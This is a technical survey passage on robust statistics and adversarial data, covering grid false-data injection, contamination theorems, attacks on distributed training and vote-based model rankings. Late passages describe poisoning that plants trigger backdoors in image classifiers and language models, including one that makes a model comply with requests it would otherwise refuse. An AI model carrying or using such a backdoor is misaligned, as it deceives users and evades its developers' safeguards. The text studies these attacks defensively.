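The layout of the grid explains the first two rows. To change the angle at one bus undetected, an attacker has to alter the bus's own meter, both meters on each of its lines, and the meter at each neighbouring bus. A bus with k lines to k different neighbours therefore requires 3k + 1 meters, so a bus at the end of a single line needs 4 and one with three lines needs 10. This number depends on the bus's connections, not the size of the grid, and the smallest attack took four meters in all five grids, including the one with only nine buses. Finding those four in the largest grid took a tenth of a second on an ordinary computer.

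These figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to alter. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls a random set. With 30 per cent of the meters, the chance that an undetectable attack existed was about 0.6 in the 300-bus grid and 0.1 in the 118-bus grid. The attacker still had to calculate the right false values. Random faults would have to hit a suitable set of meters and also happen to produce readings that match Hc. The residual test is therefore a sensible precaution against accidents, but someone who knows H can defeat it by altering four meters.

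### Splitting the grid and protecting meters

Mili, Cheniae and Rousseeuw proposed splitting the grid into smaller islands and fitting each one separately. The limit then applies to each island, so the grid as a whole can withstand many more bad readings if they are scattered, but an attacker has no reason to scatter them. The bus at the end of a single line still has only four meters whose readings depend on its angle, whichever island it is in, and readings that are consistent across the whole grid are also consistent within each island.

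In simulations reported in *Robust State Estimation of Power Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Ahmadi, 2023), LTS applied to islands did better than Huber's fit and least absolute deviations, including when the attacker also falsified H. But all the robust methods showed limits, especially under coordinated attacks. *Enhancing the Resiliency and Cybersecurity of Power System State Estimation* (Miles, 2022) reports simulations in which S- and MM-estimators gave more accurate estimates than Huber's fit or least squares with a residual test when the attacker falsified the layout of a small grid. High-breakdown fits are therefore useful against an attacker who cannot make all the necessary changes.

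A robust fit can also stop the damage from spreading. Jin, Lavaei and colleagues (2019), in *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation*, studied an attacker who corrupts all the data from one region. They accept that no method can recover the state inside that region. With least squares, the errors spread throughout the grid. Their method, which is equivalent to minimising Huber's loss with some physical constraints, kept the errors inside the region in simulations. They prove that it recovers the state outside the region if every line on the boundary meets a condition that operators can check in advance.

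To rule out undetectable attacks, the operators have to protect some meters from any falsification. The protected meters must determine the whole state on their own, since otherwise some c would leave all their readings unchanged. In the small grid, protecting meters 1 and 2 is enough, but protecting meters 1 and 4 is not, because both measure x₁. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than n − p meters can always find an undetectable attack, so the operators must protect at least p meters, or about 300 of the 1,122.

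Protecting meters only works if the estimation method takes account of which ones are protected. Suppose meters 1 and 2 are secure and the attacker raises meters 3 and 4 by 1. The residual test raises an alarm, but the false state again fits four meters and the true state only three. LTS would reject the reading from meter 1, which the operators know is genuine, unless they prevent it from doing so.

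Even then, some attacks remain possible because the test has to tolerate ordinary meter errors. Liu and colleagues call an attack that exploits this tolerance a generalised false data injection attack, and prove that the error it can cause is limited whenever no exact attack exists. For example, with meters 1 and 2 secure, raising meters 3 and 4 by 0.16 each keeps the test total just within the limit of 7.8 and moves the least-squares estimate of x₁ by 0.10, or 10 megawatts. Without protection, the attacker could move the estimate by any amount.

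### Could anyone do this to a real grid?

The 2009 paper warned of blackouts over large areas but acknowledged that the attack demands a lot of the attacker. The 2011 article concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit such attacks and that they pose no immediate threat. Liu and colleagues gave four reasons. First, the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which normally only the control centre knows and which often changes because of maintenance and breakdowns. Second, the attacker needs access to meters, many of them in guarded substations, or to the readings on their way to the control centre. Third, the DC model is inaccurate for large grids. Fourth, experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

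Later work has weakened the protection that the AC model seemed to offer. In that model z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function, and the attacker adds

h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

If an attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the measurements, where h(x) is the set of measurements expected in state x, the residuals at x̂ + c are the same as the original ones at x̂. In the DC model the added error is Hc whatever x̂ is, but in the AC model the attacker has to know x̂, the operators' current estimate, to calculate it. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes nonlinearity as an advantage that the operator loses if the attacker learns the estimated state.

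Xiao and Weng argue that the attacker may not need to know h exactly either. The residual test measures how far the readings are from the set of physically possible readings, so it misses false readings that are close enough to that set. Xiao and Weng learned the set's shape from past readings and the general form of the power-flow equations, and used it to illustrate how residual tests fail on simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. They note that outside companies increasingly process such readings, which gives attackers more chances to obtain them. This weakens the first of the four obstacles, but the attacker still has to alter the meters.

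Recent researchers are most sceptical about the attacker's access. Islam, Serpedin and Takiddin (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, criticise studies that assume the attacker knows the grid in detail, and warn that ignoring limits on access can exaggerate what an attacker can do. An attacker who controls only some of the sensors has to make the false readings consistent with those they cannot change. In the small grid, an attacker without access to meter 3 cannot change x₁ alone undetected. They could still raise both angles by the same amount, but only by altering meters 1, 2, 4 and 5.

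Evidence from real equipment is scarce, at least for attacks inside substations. *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies of substation security rarely used industrial-grade devices, typically falsified one quantity at a time, and seldom examined coordinated false data that stay physically consistent. The paper concerns protection devices, which disconnect faulty equipment, and deceiving them is different from shifting a control centre's estimate of the whole grid.

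In *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity*, Singer, Pandey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 18 experts about four kinds of attack, including false data injection. The experts disagreed widely about how likely the attacks were and how much damage they would do. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to unrealistic simulations. A Carnegie Mellon University summary gives the example of studies in which the attacker can manipulate every sensor in a region. The research also found that some other threats, such as taking over circuit breakers when the grid is already under strain, are more feasible than earlier models suggested.

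An attacker with enough access to falsify ten meters may have simpler options. In 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours by targeting the circuit breakers of three distribution companies, according to Ahmadi's list of incidents. False readings would be more useful to someone who wanted to hide an overloaded line from the operators until it failed.

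## Guarantees against a worst-case attacker, and their limits

Power grids are fragile partly because only a few meters carry information about each angle. In many other regressions, every row of data carries some information about every coefficient. For these regressions, theorists have proved limits on the error that any attacker can cause, even one who reads all the data and knows the method. Such limits are much more informative than a breakdown point, and they are the strongest argument that robust statistics is already a security tool.

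### Strong contamination

The theorems assume strong contamination. An attacker inspects n clean rows, drawn independently from one distribution, and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values, in the predictors as well as the responses. The analyst then fits the regression without knowing which rows are false. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, note that this model assumes nothing about the false rows except their number, so it also covers weaker attackers such as the one in Huber's model.

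A typical theorem guarantees that, whatever the attacker does, the estimate will probably lie within a stated distance of the truth. Unlike a breakdown point, such a guarantee can also rule out small attacks. A guaranteed distance of less than 0.31 would rule out the attack on Huber's fit in the six-point example.

### Two slopes that no method can tell apart

The guaranteed distance cannot be zero. Suppose the line passes through the origin, the predictor is standard normal, and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of clean rows when the true slope is b₁ and b₂, respectively. When the slopes are close, the distributions nearly coincide. The density of P₂ is higher than that of P₁ in some places, by a total of t, called the total variation distance, and lower in others by the same total.

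Suppose first that the attacker can only add rows, which make up a share ε of the final data. If the true slope is b₁, they add rows where P₂ is higher, in proportion to the gap. If it is b₂, they add rows where P₁ is higher. Either way, the final data follow the distribution

(1 − ε) × max(P₁, P₂)

so no method can tell which slope is true, however much data there is. The maximum of the two distributions has a total of 1 + t, and probabilities must add up to 1, so the attack requires t = ε/(1 − ε). For this regression

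t = (2/π) × arctan(|b₁ − b₂| / 2σ)

With ε = 0.05, t is 0.053 and the slopes are 0.166σ apart. Any estimate is at least 0.083σ away from one of them, and that one could be the true slope. For small ε the unavoidable error is about 1.6σε, or "of order σε". The standard error of least squares on 10,000 clean rows is only 0.01σ. More data would reduce the standard error but not the 0.083σ.

The false rows in this attack are not outliers. About half of them lie within 1.2σ of the true line, and only about 1 per cent lie more than 3σ away.

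Under strong contamination, the attacker can also remove good rows, which roughly doubles the damage. They can turn both P₁ and P₂ into the distribution halfway between them, as long as t is at most 2ε. The unavoidable error is σ × tan(πε), or 0.158σ when ε is 0.05. Sampling variation would produce an error of that size with only 40 clean rows.

Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, states the general theorem, which applies to any statistical model and any measure of error. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) calls the extra error the "price of robustness". Moradi, Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, prove that if an attacker corrupts a constant share of the data, no method of fitting a smooth curve can guarantee an error that shrinks to zero.

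### A fit that reaches the limit

For a line through the origin, a very simple estimator, the median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, achieves the best possible guarantee. An attacker who replaces 5 per cent of the rows can move this median no further than the 45th or 55th percentile of the clean ratios. In a large sample, those percentiles are 0.158σ from the true slope, which is exactly the limit above.

The unweighted median counts every row's ratio once, whereas least absolute deviations takes a median that weights them by predictor size, so a single row with an enormous predictor can determine the slope. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* that the error of least absolute deviations is therefore unbounded when an attacker can falsify predictors.

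Regression depth extends the idea to several predictors. For any candidate coefficients and any direction among the predictors, we can compute the share of rows in which the residual has the same sign as the row's position along that direction. On clean data, this share is about one half in every direction for the true coefficients, and lower in at least one direction for wrong ones. A candidate's depth is its lowest share across all directions, and the deepest fit is the candidate with the greatest depth. Attackers can change each share by at most ε, which limits how far they can move the deepest fit.

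Gao proved that the error of the deepest fit is of order

σ × (√(p/n) + ε)

where p is the number of predictors. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This is a stricter standard than the breakdown point. Gao cites an example of a method with a high breakdown point that falls short of the best rate, whereas any method that achieves the best rate must have a high breakdown point.

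The formula also gives a more useful measure of how much corruption an analyst can ignore. With one predictor and 10,000 rows, replacing 32 rows can cause an error as large as the standard error of least squares. With a million rows, it takes 318. The number grows only with the square root of the sample size, so the share of corrupted rows an analyst can ignore shrinks as data sets grow.

Finding the deepest fit, however, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of predictors. For decades, analysts with many predictors had to choose between methods that were too slow to run and methods an attacker could defeat.

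### Finding harmful rows by their direction

Attacks are easier to hide when there are many predictors. Suppose each row contributes a list of 400 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst wants their average. A typical clean row lies about 20 units from the centre, because √400 = 20. An attacker can therefore place 5 per cent of the rows 20 units away, all in the same direction, which moves the average by 1 unit, and no test based on distance from the centre will detect them. Taking the median of each number separately does not solve this, because an attacker can shift each median by 0.066, for a combined shift of 1.3 units across the 400 numbers (0.066 × √400).

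What gives the false rows away is that they all point in the same direction. Along that direction the variance of the data is about 20, compared with about 1 in any other. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built a defence on this observation. SEVER applies it to gradients. The gradient of a row shows how the fitted coefficients would have to change to fit that row better. In linear regression it is the row's residual times its predictors, apart from the sign, so it combines the same two factors as the influence function. SEVER works as follows:

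1. Fit the model to all the rows, by least squares for example.
2. Compute each row's gradient at the fitted coefficients and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each row a score, the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. If the total score is no larger than clean rows could produce, stop. Otherwise, pick a random threshold between zero and the highest score, and remove every row at or above it.
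6. Fit the model again to the remaining rows and repeat.

The random threshold makes a row's chance of removal proportional to its score. As long as the false rows account for most of the total score, SEVER removes more false rows than good ones on average.

It can stop safely once the variance is small. To move the average gradient by m, a share ε of the rows must lie about m/ε away from the rest, which adds about ε × (m/ε)², or m²/ε, to the variance. If the variance is at most s², then m can be at most about s√ε. This limit does not depend on the number of predictors. But √ε is much larger than ε when ε is small. For example, when ε is 0.05, √ε is about 0.22.

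Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on data about drug compounds, with 410 predictors and 3,084 training rows. They added false rows designed to cancel the relationship between the predictors and the response, so that ridge regression would predict zero for everything. With 10 per cent false rows, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they mainly removed good rows. SEVER's error also stayed fairly small when the researchers tuned the attack against SEVER itself.

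When 1 per cent of the training data was false, the error of a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron rose from 3 per cent to at most 7.3 per cent with SEVER, compared with 13 to 20 per cent with other defences. But with 3 per cent false data, the error with SEVER exceeded 13 per cent in the worst case. Some false emails had zero gradient at first because the model classified them correctly. They became harmful and detectable only after SEVER had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4 per cent or less in all six attacks that had caused problems.

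These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover them. For linear regression, the theorem requires a number of rows proportional to p⁵/ε², and with 410 predictors p⁵ alone is about 10¹³. The 2026 tests of stealthy poisoning also included SEVER, and most of the defences tested did more harm than good at the stealthiest setting.

### Rates and sample sizes in 2026

Later algorithms need far fewer rows. Adil and colleagues compare the best ones for normally distributed predictors whose correlations the analyst does not know. The comparison depends heavily on the condition number κ, the ratio of the predictors' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. Two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.6 have a κ of 4.

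The table omits constants and most logarithms, so the figures in its last two columns are rough. They assume 1,000 predictors, ε = 0.05 and κ = 4.

| Method | Rows needed | Error | Rows in the example | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest fit, exponential time | p/ε² | σε | 400,000 | 0.05σ |
| Polynomial time | p²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | 400 million | 0.15σ |
| Fast, 2020 and 2021 | p/ε | σκ√ε | 20,000 | 0.89σ |
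| Fast, 2026 | p/ε⁴ | σ√(κε) | 160 million | 0.45σ |

The fast algorithms run in time nearly proportional to the size of the data when κ is small. The 2026 algorithm, from Adil and colleagues, has half the error of the earlier fast ones in this example, but needs thousands of times as many rows. Another earlier algorithm had the same error as the 2026 one but needed a number of rows that grew with p², so the improvement matters most when the number of predictors is very large.

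Adil and colleagues also give evidence that fast algorithms cannot do much better. They prove this for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages and include most practical methods, such as gradient descent. An efficient algorithm of this kind needs a number of rows that grows roughly with p² to get an error well below √(κε). So computing time also limits security. In the example, 400,000 rows contain enough information to limit the error to about 0.05σ, but no known algorithm can achieve this in a reasonable time.

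### Does it help an attacker to see the data?

Strong contamination lets the attacker see the whole sample. Many real attackers can't, so the theorems might seem too pessimistic. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) compares this adaptive attacker with an oblivious one, who knows the method and the distribution but must decide how to corrupt the data before the sample is drawn.

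Seeing the data can help an attacker a great deal when the method is badly chosen. Blanc and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that counts heads in a series of fair coin tosses and answers yes if the number is divisible by 100. An oblivious attacker, who cannot see the tosses, can hardly change the chance of a yes, but one who sees them can always produce a yes by altering at most 50. However, Blanc and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms respond to both attackers in nearly the same way. Every algorithm they knew of with proven robustness could be written in that form.

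Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every algorithm. The analyst collects a much larger sample than the algorithm needs, lets the attacker corrupt it, and runs the algorithm on a random subsample. The attacker may know every row in the large sample, but not which ones the analyst will use. In the coin example, the attacker can no longer control the last two digits of the count. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a data set private gives little extra protection. The drug-dose attacks built on substitute samples also support this conclusion.

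The equivalence holds only "up to polynomial factors". If the algorithm needs n rows, the theorem requires a sample of order n⁴, multiplied by further terms. For n = 1,000, that is already 10¹² rows. This upper limit may be far too cautious, but some increase is unavoidable. For example, suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many different values a list contains, when all are equally common. If there are a million, a few thousand random draws are enough, because the analyst can estimate the total from the number of repeats. If an attacker sees the draws and deletes the repeats, the analyst needs on the order of a million draws.

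In one case, no increase in sample size is large enough. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a set of distributions that an analyst can learn when an oblivious attacker adds data, but not when an adaptive one does. The adaptive attacker adds points that make samples from two different distributions look alike. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result, because the sample size they require depends on the number of possible data values, which is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived", and nothing similar happens with ordinary linear regression.

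In regression, it matters more whether the attacker can match false responses to predictors. Some researchers use "oblivious" for a much weaker attacker, whose changes to the responses are unrelated even to the predictors in the same row. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies this attacker when the correct responses have no error. The analyst can then recover the coefficients exactly even if most of the responses are false.

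Suppose that only a share α of the n responses is correct. The true coefficients fit all αn of those rows exactly. Any other coefficients fit only about p rows exactly, where p is the number of predictors, because changes unrelated to the predictors do not fall on a common plane. The true coefficients can therefore be identified once αn is larger than p. With 10 predictors and 90 per cent false responses, this takes a little over 100 rows. The known efficient algorithms need about p/α² rows, or 1,000 in this example, and the 2025 paper gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the α². An attacker who could see the predictors would put the false 90 per cent on another plane, which would then fit more rows than the true coefficients do.

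The 2026 paper on corrupted responses covers an attacker between these extremes, who sees the predictors and chooses false responses to match, but can change only randomly selected rows. The unavoidable error shrinks as the data grow, though extremely slowly. With one predictor and ε = 0.05, going from 10,000 rows to 100 million only halves it. The best method relies on leverage points, the rows with extreme predictors, because a false response there does less damage to the slope. These rows are the most valuable data when nobody can fake them. The advantage disappears if the attacker may also choose the rows, because a 5 per cent budget would let them corrupt every row whose predictor lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean.

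### When the assumptions fail

Many of these algorithms need to know ε. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026), a study of robust fits to time series, assumes that the analyst knows the number of outliers and cites five earlier papers that do the same. SEVER's experiments also used ε to decide how many rows to remove. One way around this is to fit the model under several settings and use the data to choose between them. The median of ratios does not use ε.

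But an analyst who doesn't know ε, the fraction of false rows, cannot tell how far to trust the answer. The largest error of the median of ratios is 0.03σ if 1 per cent of the rows are false, 0.16σ at 5 per cent, 0.73σ at 20 per cent and 3.1σ at 40 per cent. Data that look clean do not prove that ε is small, because false rows can imitate clean ones. The analyst has to base an upper limit on ε on knowledge of the attacker's access.

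Limiting the predictors' variance is not enough for any robust guarantee. Suppose a predictor is 0 in 96 per cent of the rows and 5 or −5 in the rest. Its variance is 1, the same as that of a standard normal predictor, but an attacker with a 5 per cent budget can replace every row where it is nonzero and so set its coefficient to anything. The theorems therefore add conditions that rule out such predictors.

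Strongly correlated predictors cause a different problem because they make κ large, and the fast algorithms only have guarantees when εκ is below some constant. Two predictors with a correlation of 0.98 have a κ of 99, so εκ is about 5 when ε is 0.05. Adil and colleagues give evidence that when data is limited and εκ is large, efficient algorithms may do little better than setting every coefficient to zero.

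Finally, most of these results measure error as an average over the whole population. For linear regression, the usual measure is the typical difference between the fitted model's predictions and the true model's. This difference could be 0.15σ overall but 1.5σ for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, if predictions for everyone else are perfect. An attacker can therefore harm that group without violating the guarantee, as with TRIM and the patients who carried the gene variant.

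### Small shifts in distributed training

Researchers have also used medians and trimmed means to protect the training of neural networks. In distributed training, a server sends the current model to many computers, called workers. Each worker trains the model on its own share of the data and returns the new parameters, which the server averages. A single faulty or malicious worker can ruin the average, so by 2018 researchers had proposed several robust replacements. Trimmed means drop extreme values of each parameter separately. Krum keeps only the parameters of the worker whose parameters are closest to those of its neighbours, and Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed mean.

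*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) pointed out that the designers of these rules had assumed an attacker needs to make large changes. In the paper's attack, the corrupted workers all shifted every parameter slightly, staying within the range in which honest workers naturally differ. The attacker could estimate that range from the corrupted workers' own data, without seeing the honest workers' data.

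The next table shows how much accuracy fell on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, when a fifth of the workers shifted their parameters by one standard deviation.

| How the server combined the parameters | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The plain average did best because, as in the central-value example from the drug-dose section, false values close to the clean ones moved the robust estimates further than the mean. The error in any one parameter is modest and well within the theoretical limits, but this network had about a million parameters, and all of them moved at once over many rounds.

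Baruch and colleagues also used smaller shifts to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger, in this case a small bright square in the corner of an image. More than 80 per cent of CIFAR10 images with the square fooled the models trained with each of the three robust rules, compared with 7 per cent for the plain average. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 7 to 15 per cent under the robust rules. In a test on handwritten digits with larger shifts, the backdoor also worked against plain averaging, every time. Baruch and colleagues did not recommend averaging, since older and cruder attacks defeat it easily.

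A filter like SEVER searches for this kind of shared direction. But the theorems behind it require more data points than parameters. This case had 51 workers and a million parameters, so the theorems don't guarantee that the filter would work.

Later defences do more than trim each parameter. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) cites several, including resampling, which mixes the workers' updates at random before combining them, and FLTrust, from 2021. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small set of trusted data and gives less weight to workers whose updates point in a different direction. Like the protected meters in a power grid, the trusted data provides information that the attacker cannot falsify, so FLTrust does not rely on honest workers outvoting the others.

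### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Every guarantee so far measures the attacker's power as a share of the data, which can be misleading for large language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Under that assumption, attacks get harder as the collections grow.

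In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

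The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An earlier study had assumed 0.1 per cent, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, or about 600 times as many as the attack used.

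Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. There the backdoor made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

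A simple regression shows how this can happen. Add a predictor that equals 1 if a row contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. No clean row contains it, so the clean data carry no information about its coefficient. If the attacker adds k rows with the trigger, each with a response r above what the rest of the model predicts, least squares sets the coefficient to r. With a penalty of λ times the squared coefficient, added to the sum of squared residuals, it becomes

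r × k / (k + λ)

The number of clean rows does not appear in this formula, so adding a million more would not help. Whether the attacker needs 10 rows or 250 depends on the penalty. Robust regression would not help either, because the poisoned rows fit the model perfectly and so cannot be detected by their residuals. A language model is far more complicated, and Souly and colleagues suggest another factor, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

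The result is consistent with the theorems about average error. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can have almost the same average error as a clean one. As the training set grows, the poisoned share falls towards zero and any guarantee based on that share appears stronger, even though the attack gets no harder.

The largest model in these experiments was small by 2026 standards, and the researchers chose a fairly harmless misbehaviour, producing gibberish, because it is easy to measure during training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. A developer may also remove some of the documents before training, so an attacker would have to publish more than 250 to be sure that enough got through. Whether enough get through still depends on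 how many documents the attacker can publish and how good the developer's filters are, not on what percentage of the web those documents make up.

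## Votes on AI models: how few data points decide a result

Just 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Rankings of AI models can depend on far fewer data points. In one set of 57,477 votes, deleting two votes changes which model comes first.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is the best known of these rankings. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If model i has the score θᵢ, then

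P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 73 per cent.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, express the scoring of models from votes as a logistic regression, the usual regression for yes-or-no responses. Each vote between two models is a data point, with one predictor per model. The predictor is 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. The response is 1 if the first model wins. The regression finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Chatbot Arena treats a tie as half a win and half a loss.

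### A ranking from 70 votes

Suppose models A and B have each won 10 of the 20 votes between them. A has beaten a weaker model, C, in 19 of 20 votes, and B has beaten C in 28 of 30. With C's score fixed at 0, the fitted scores are 2.77 for A and 2.74 for B. A comes first by 0.035, only because its record against C is slightly better.

The next table shows approximately how much one vote of each kind adds to A's lead over B.

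| Result | Number of votes | Effect of one vote on A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 10 | +0.087 |
| B beats A | 10 | −0.090 |
| A beats C | 19 | +0.006 |
| C beats A | 1 | −0.101 |
| B beats C | 28 | −0.004 |
| C beats B | 2 | +0.065 |

As in other regressions, each vote's effect is its residual (here, the result minus its predicted probability) multiplied by a factor that depends on which models met. Expected results have small residuals, so each of A's 19 wins over C matters little, while each of C's rare wins matters a great deal.

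Twelve of the 70 votes each add more than 0.035 to the lead, so deleting any one of them should put B first, and refitting confirms this. For example, without one of C's two wins over B, B leads by 0.034. The lead has changed by 0.069, close to the 0.065 in the table.

### Rank, drop, refit

Huang and colleagues adapted this procedure from Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, who wanted to know whether removing a small share of the data could reverse a study's conclusion. Checking every subset takes too long. Even for four data points out of 400, at one second per analysis, it would take more than 33 years. Their shortcut has four steps:

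1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Approximate each data point's effect on the result, using the influence function.
3. Remove the points with the largest effects in the direction of interest.
4. Fit the model again to what remains.

The last step guarantees that any reversal the method reports is real, even though the search for it was approximate.

Their best-known example is a trial of microcredit (small business loans) with 16,561 households in Mexico. In the full data, the estimated effect of access to microcredit on household profits was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Without one particular household, the estimate was +0.40. Without 15 households, it was +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which would normally count as good evidence that microcredit raises profits.

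That household was an extreme outlier. If the trial's two groups were about equal in size, the household's profit must have differed from its group's average by about 41,000 dollars in a fortnight. Removing it nearly halved the standard error. A fit such as Huber's, which limits the effect of large residuals, would have prevented this household from determining the sign.

But trimming outliers does not always help. Broderick and colleagues also examined a Mexican study of cash payments to poor households. Its designers had already removed very high values of household spending. The study found that spending also rose among ineligible households in the same villages, but removing three households made that effect statistically insignificant. The effect on the poor households themselves was much more robust, and reversing its sign in the last period required removing 6.6 per cent of the data.

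### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues applied the method to several public sets of votes, and to basketball results for comparison.

| Data | Who judged | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | An AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
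| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were preview versions of GPT-4. In both decisive votes, one of these versions lost to a much weaker model. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers in each pair, it chose GPT-4's answer both times. Deleting three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

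Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty, in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Changing which models shared first place in these ranks took 29 deletions, still only 0.05 per cent of the votes.

MT-bench was the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this. It also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider. The gap at the top matters on Chatbot Arena, where it took 38 deletions to change the leader after the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model.

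### Fragile without outliers

Votes cannot contain gross errors like those in the microcredit data, because the residual of a vote is never larger than 1. A robust loss therefore has little to downweight. The same fragility appears in a sample from a normal distribution, even though none of its values are wrong.

Removing a small share α of the data moves an estimate by about α times the average influence of the removed points. In 10,000 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the top 1 per cent average 2.67σ above the mean. Removing them lowers the mean by 0.027σ, or 2.7 standard errors. Robust estimators cap the influence of each point, which limits the shift but does not eliminate it.

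| Estimate | Shift after the worst 1% deletion | In its own standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.027σ | 2.7 |
| Huber (threshold 1.345σ) | 0.016σ | 1.6 |
| Median | 0.0125σ | 1.0 |

Deleting the top 100 values moves the median down 50 places in the sorted sample. The median would shift just as far if those values were enormous, but the mean would shift much further. So a robust estimator helps a lot when the most influential points are outliers, but with clean normal data it only roughly halves the shift.

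Collecting more data does not help either if the share removed stays the same, because the shifts stay the same size in units of σ while the standard errors shrink. With a million values, deleting the top 1 per cent moves the mean by 27 standard errors and the median by 10. Broderick and colleagues show that this holds for a wide class of estimates, even when the model is exactly right. Whether a result survives depends mainly on its size relative to the noise in the data. In a sample of a million, removing 1 per cent of the data could reverse an effect 20 standard errors from zero.

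### Proving that a result is stable

The method can prove that a result is fragile, but failing to find a harmful set does not prove that none exists. One reason is masking, the same problem as with the four giant stars. A method that adds up the separate effects of points can badly underestimate a group's combined effect.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found that these approximations can fail even in least squares with one predictor. They missed small clusters far from the rest of the data, and points with extreme predictors but small residuals. A simple method that removes the single most influential point, refits, recalculates the effect of every remaining point and repeats passed all their tests.

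This search still cannot prove that a result is stable, which requires an upper limit on how much deleting any given number of data points could change it. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) gave algorithms with proven guarantees for least squares with few predictors, and *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) developed faster ones and tested them on recent studies in economics and political science. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) introduced ACRE, which calculates both lower and upper limits on the change.

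ACRE's limits hold without any assumptions about how the data arose, but they are sometimes too far apart to be useful. According to *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), they are close for typical data when p + k√p is much smaller than n, where p is the number of predictors, k the number of deletions and n the sample size. With 10,000 rows and 100 deletions, p + k√p is about 330 for 10 predictors but about 4,200 for 1,000.

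### Is worst-case deletion a fair test?

The most damaging deletion possible may be an unfair test of a result if nobody is attacking. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The same model stayed first 77 times, and the leader never changed on any other data set they tried. Accidental losses are therefore much less dangerous than worst-case deletions.

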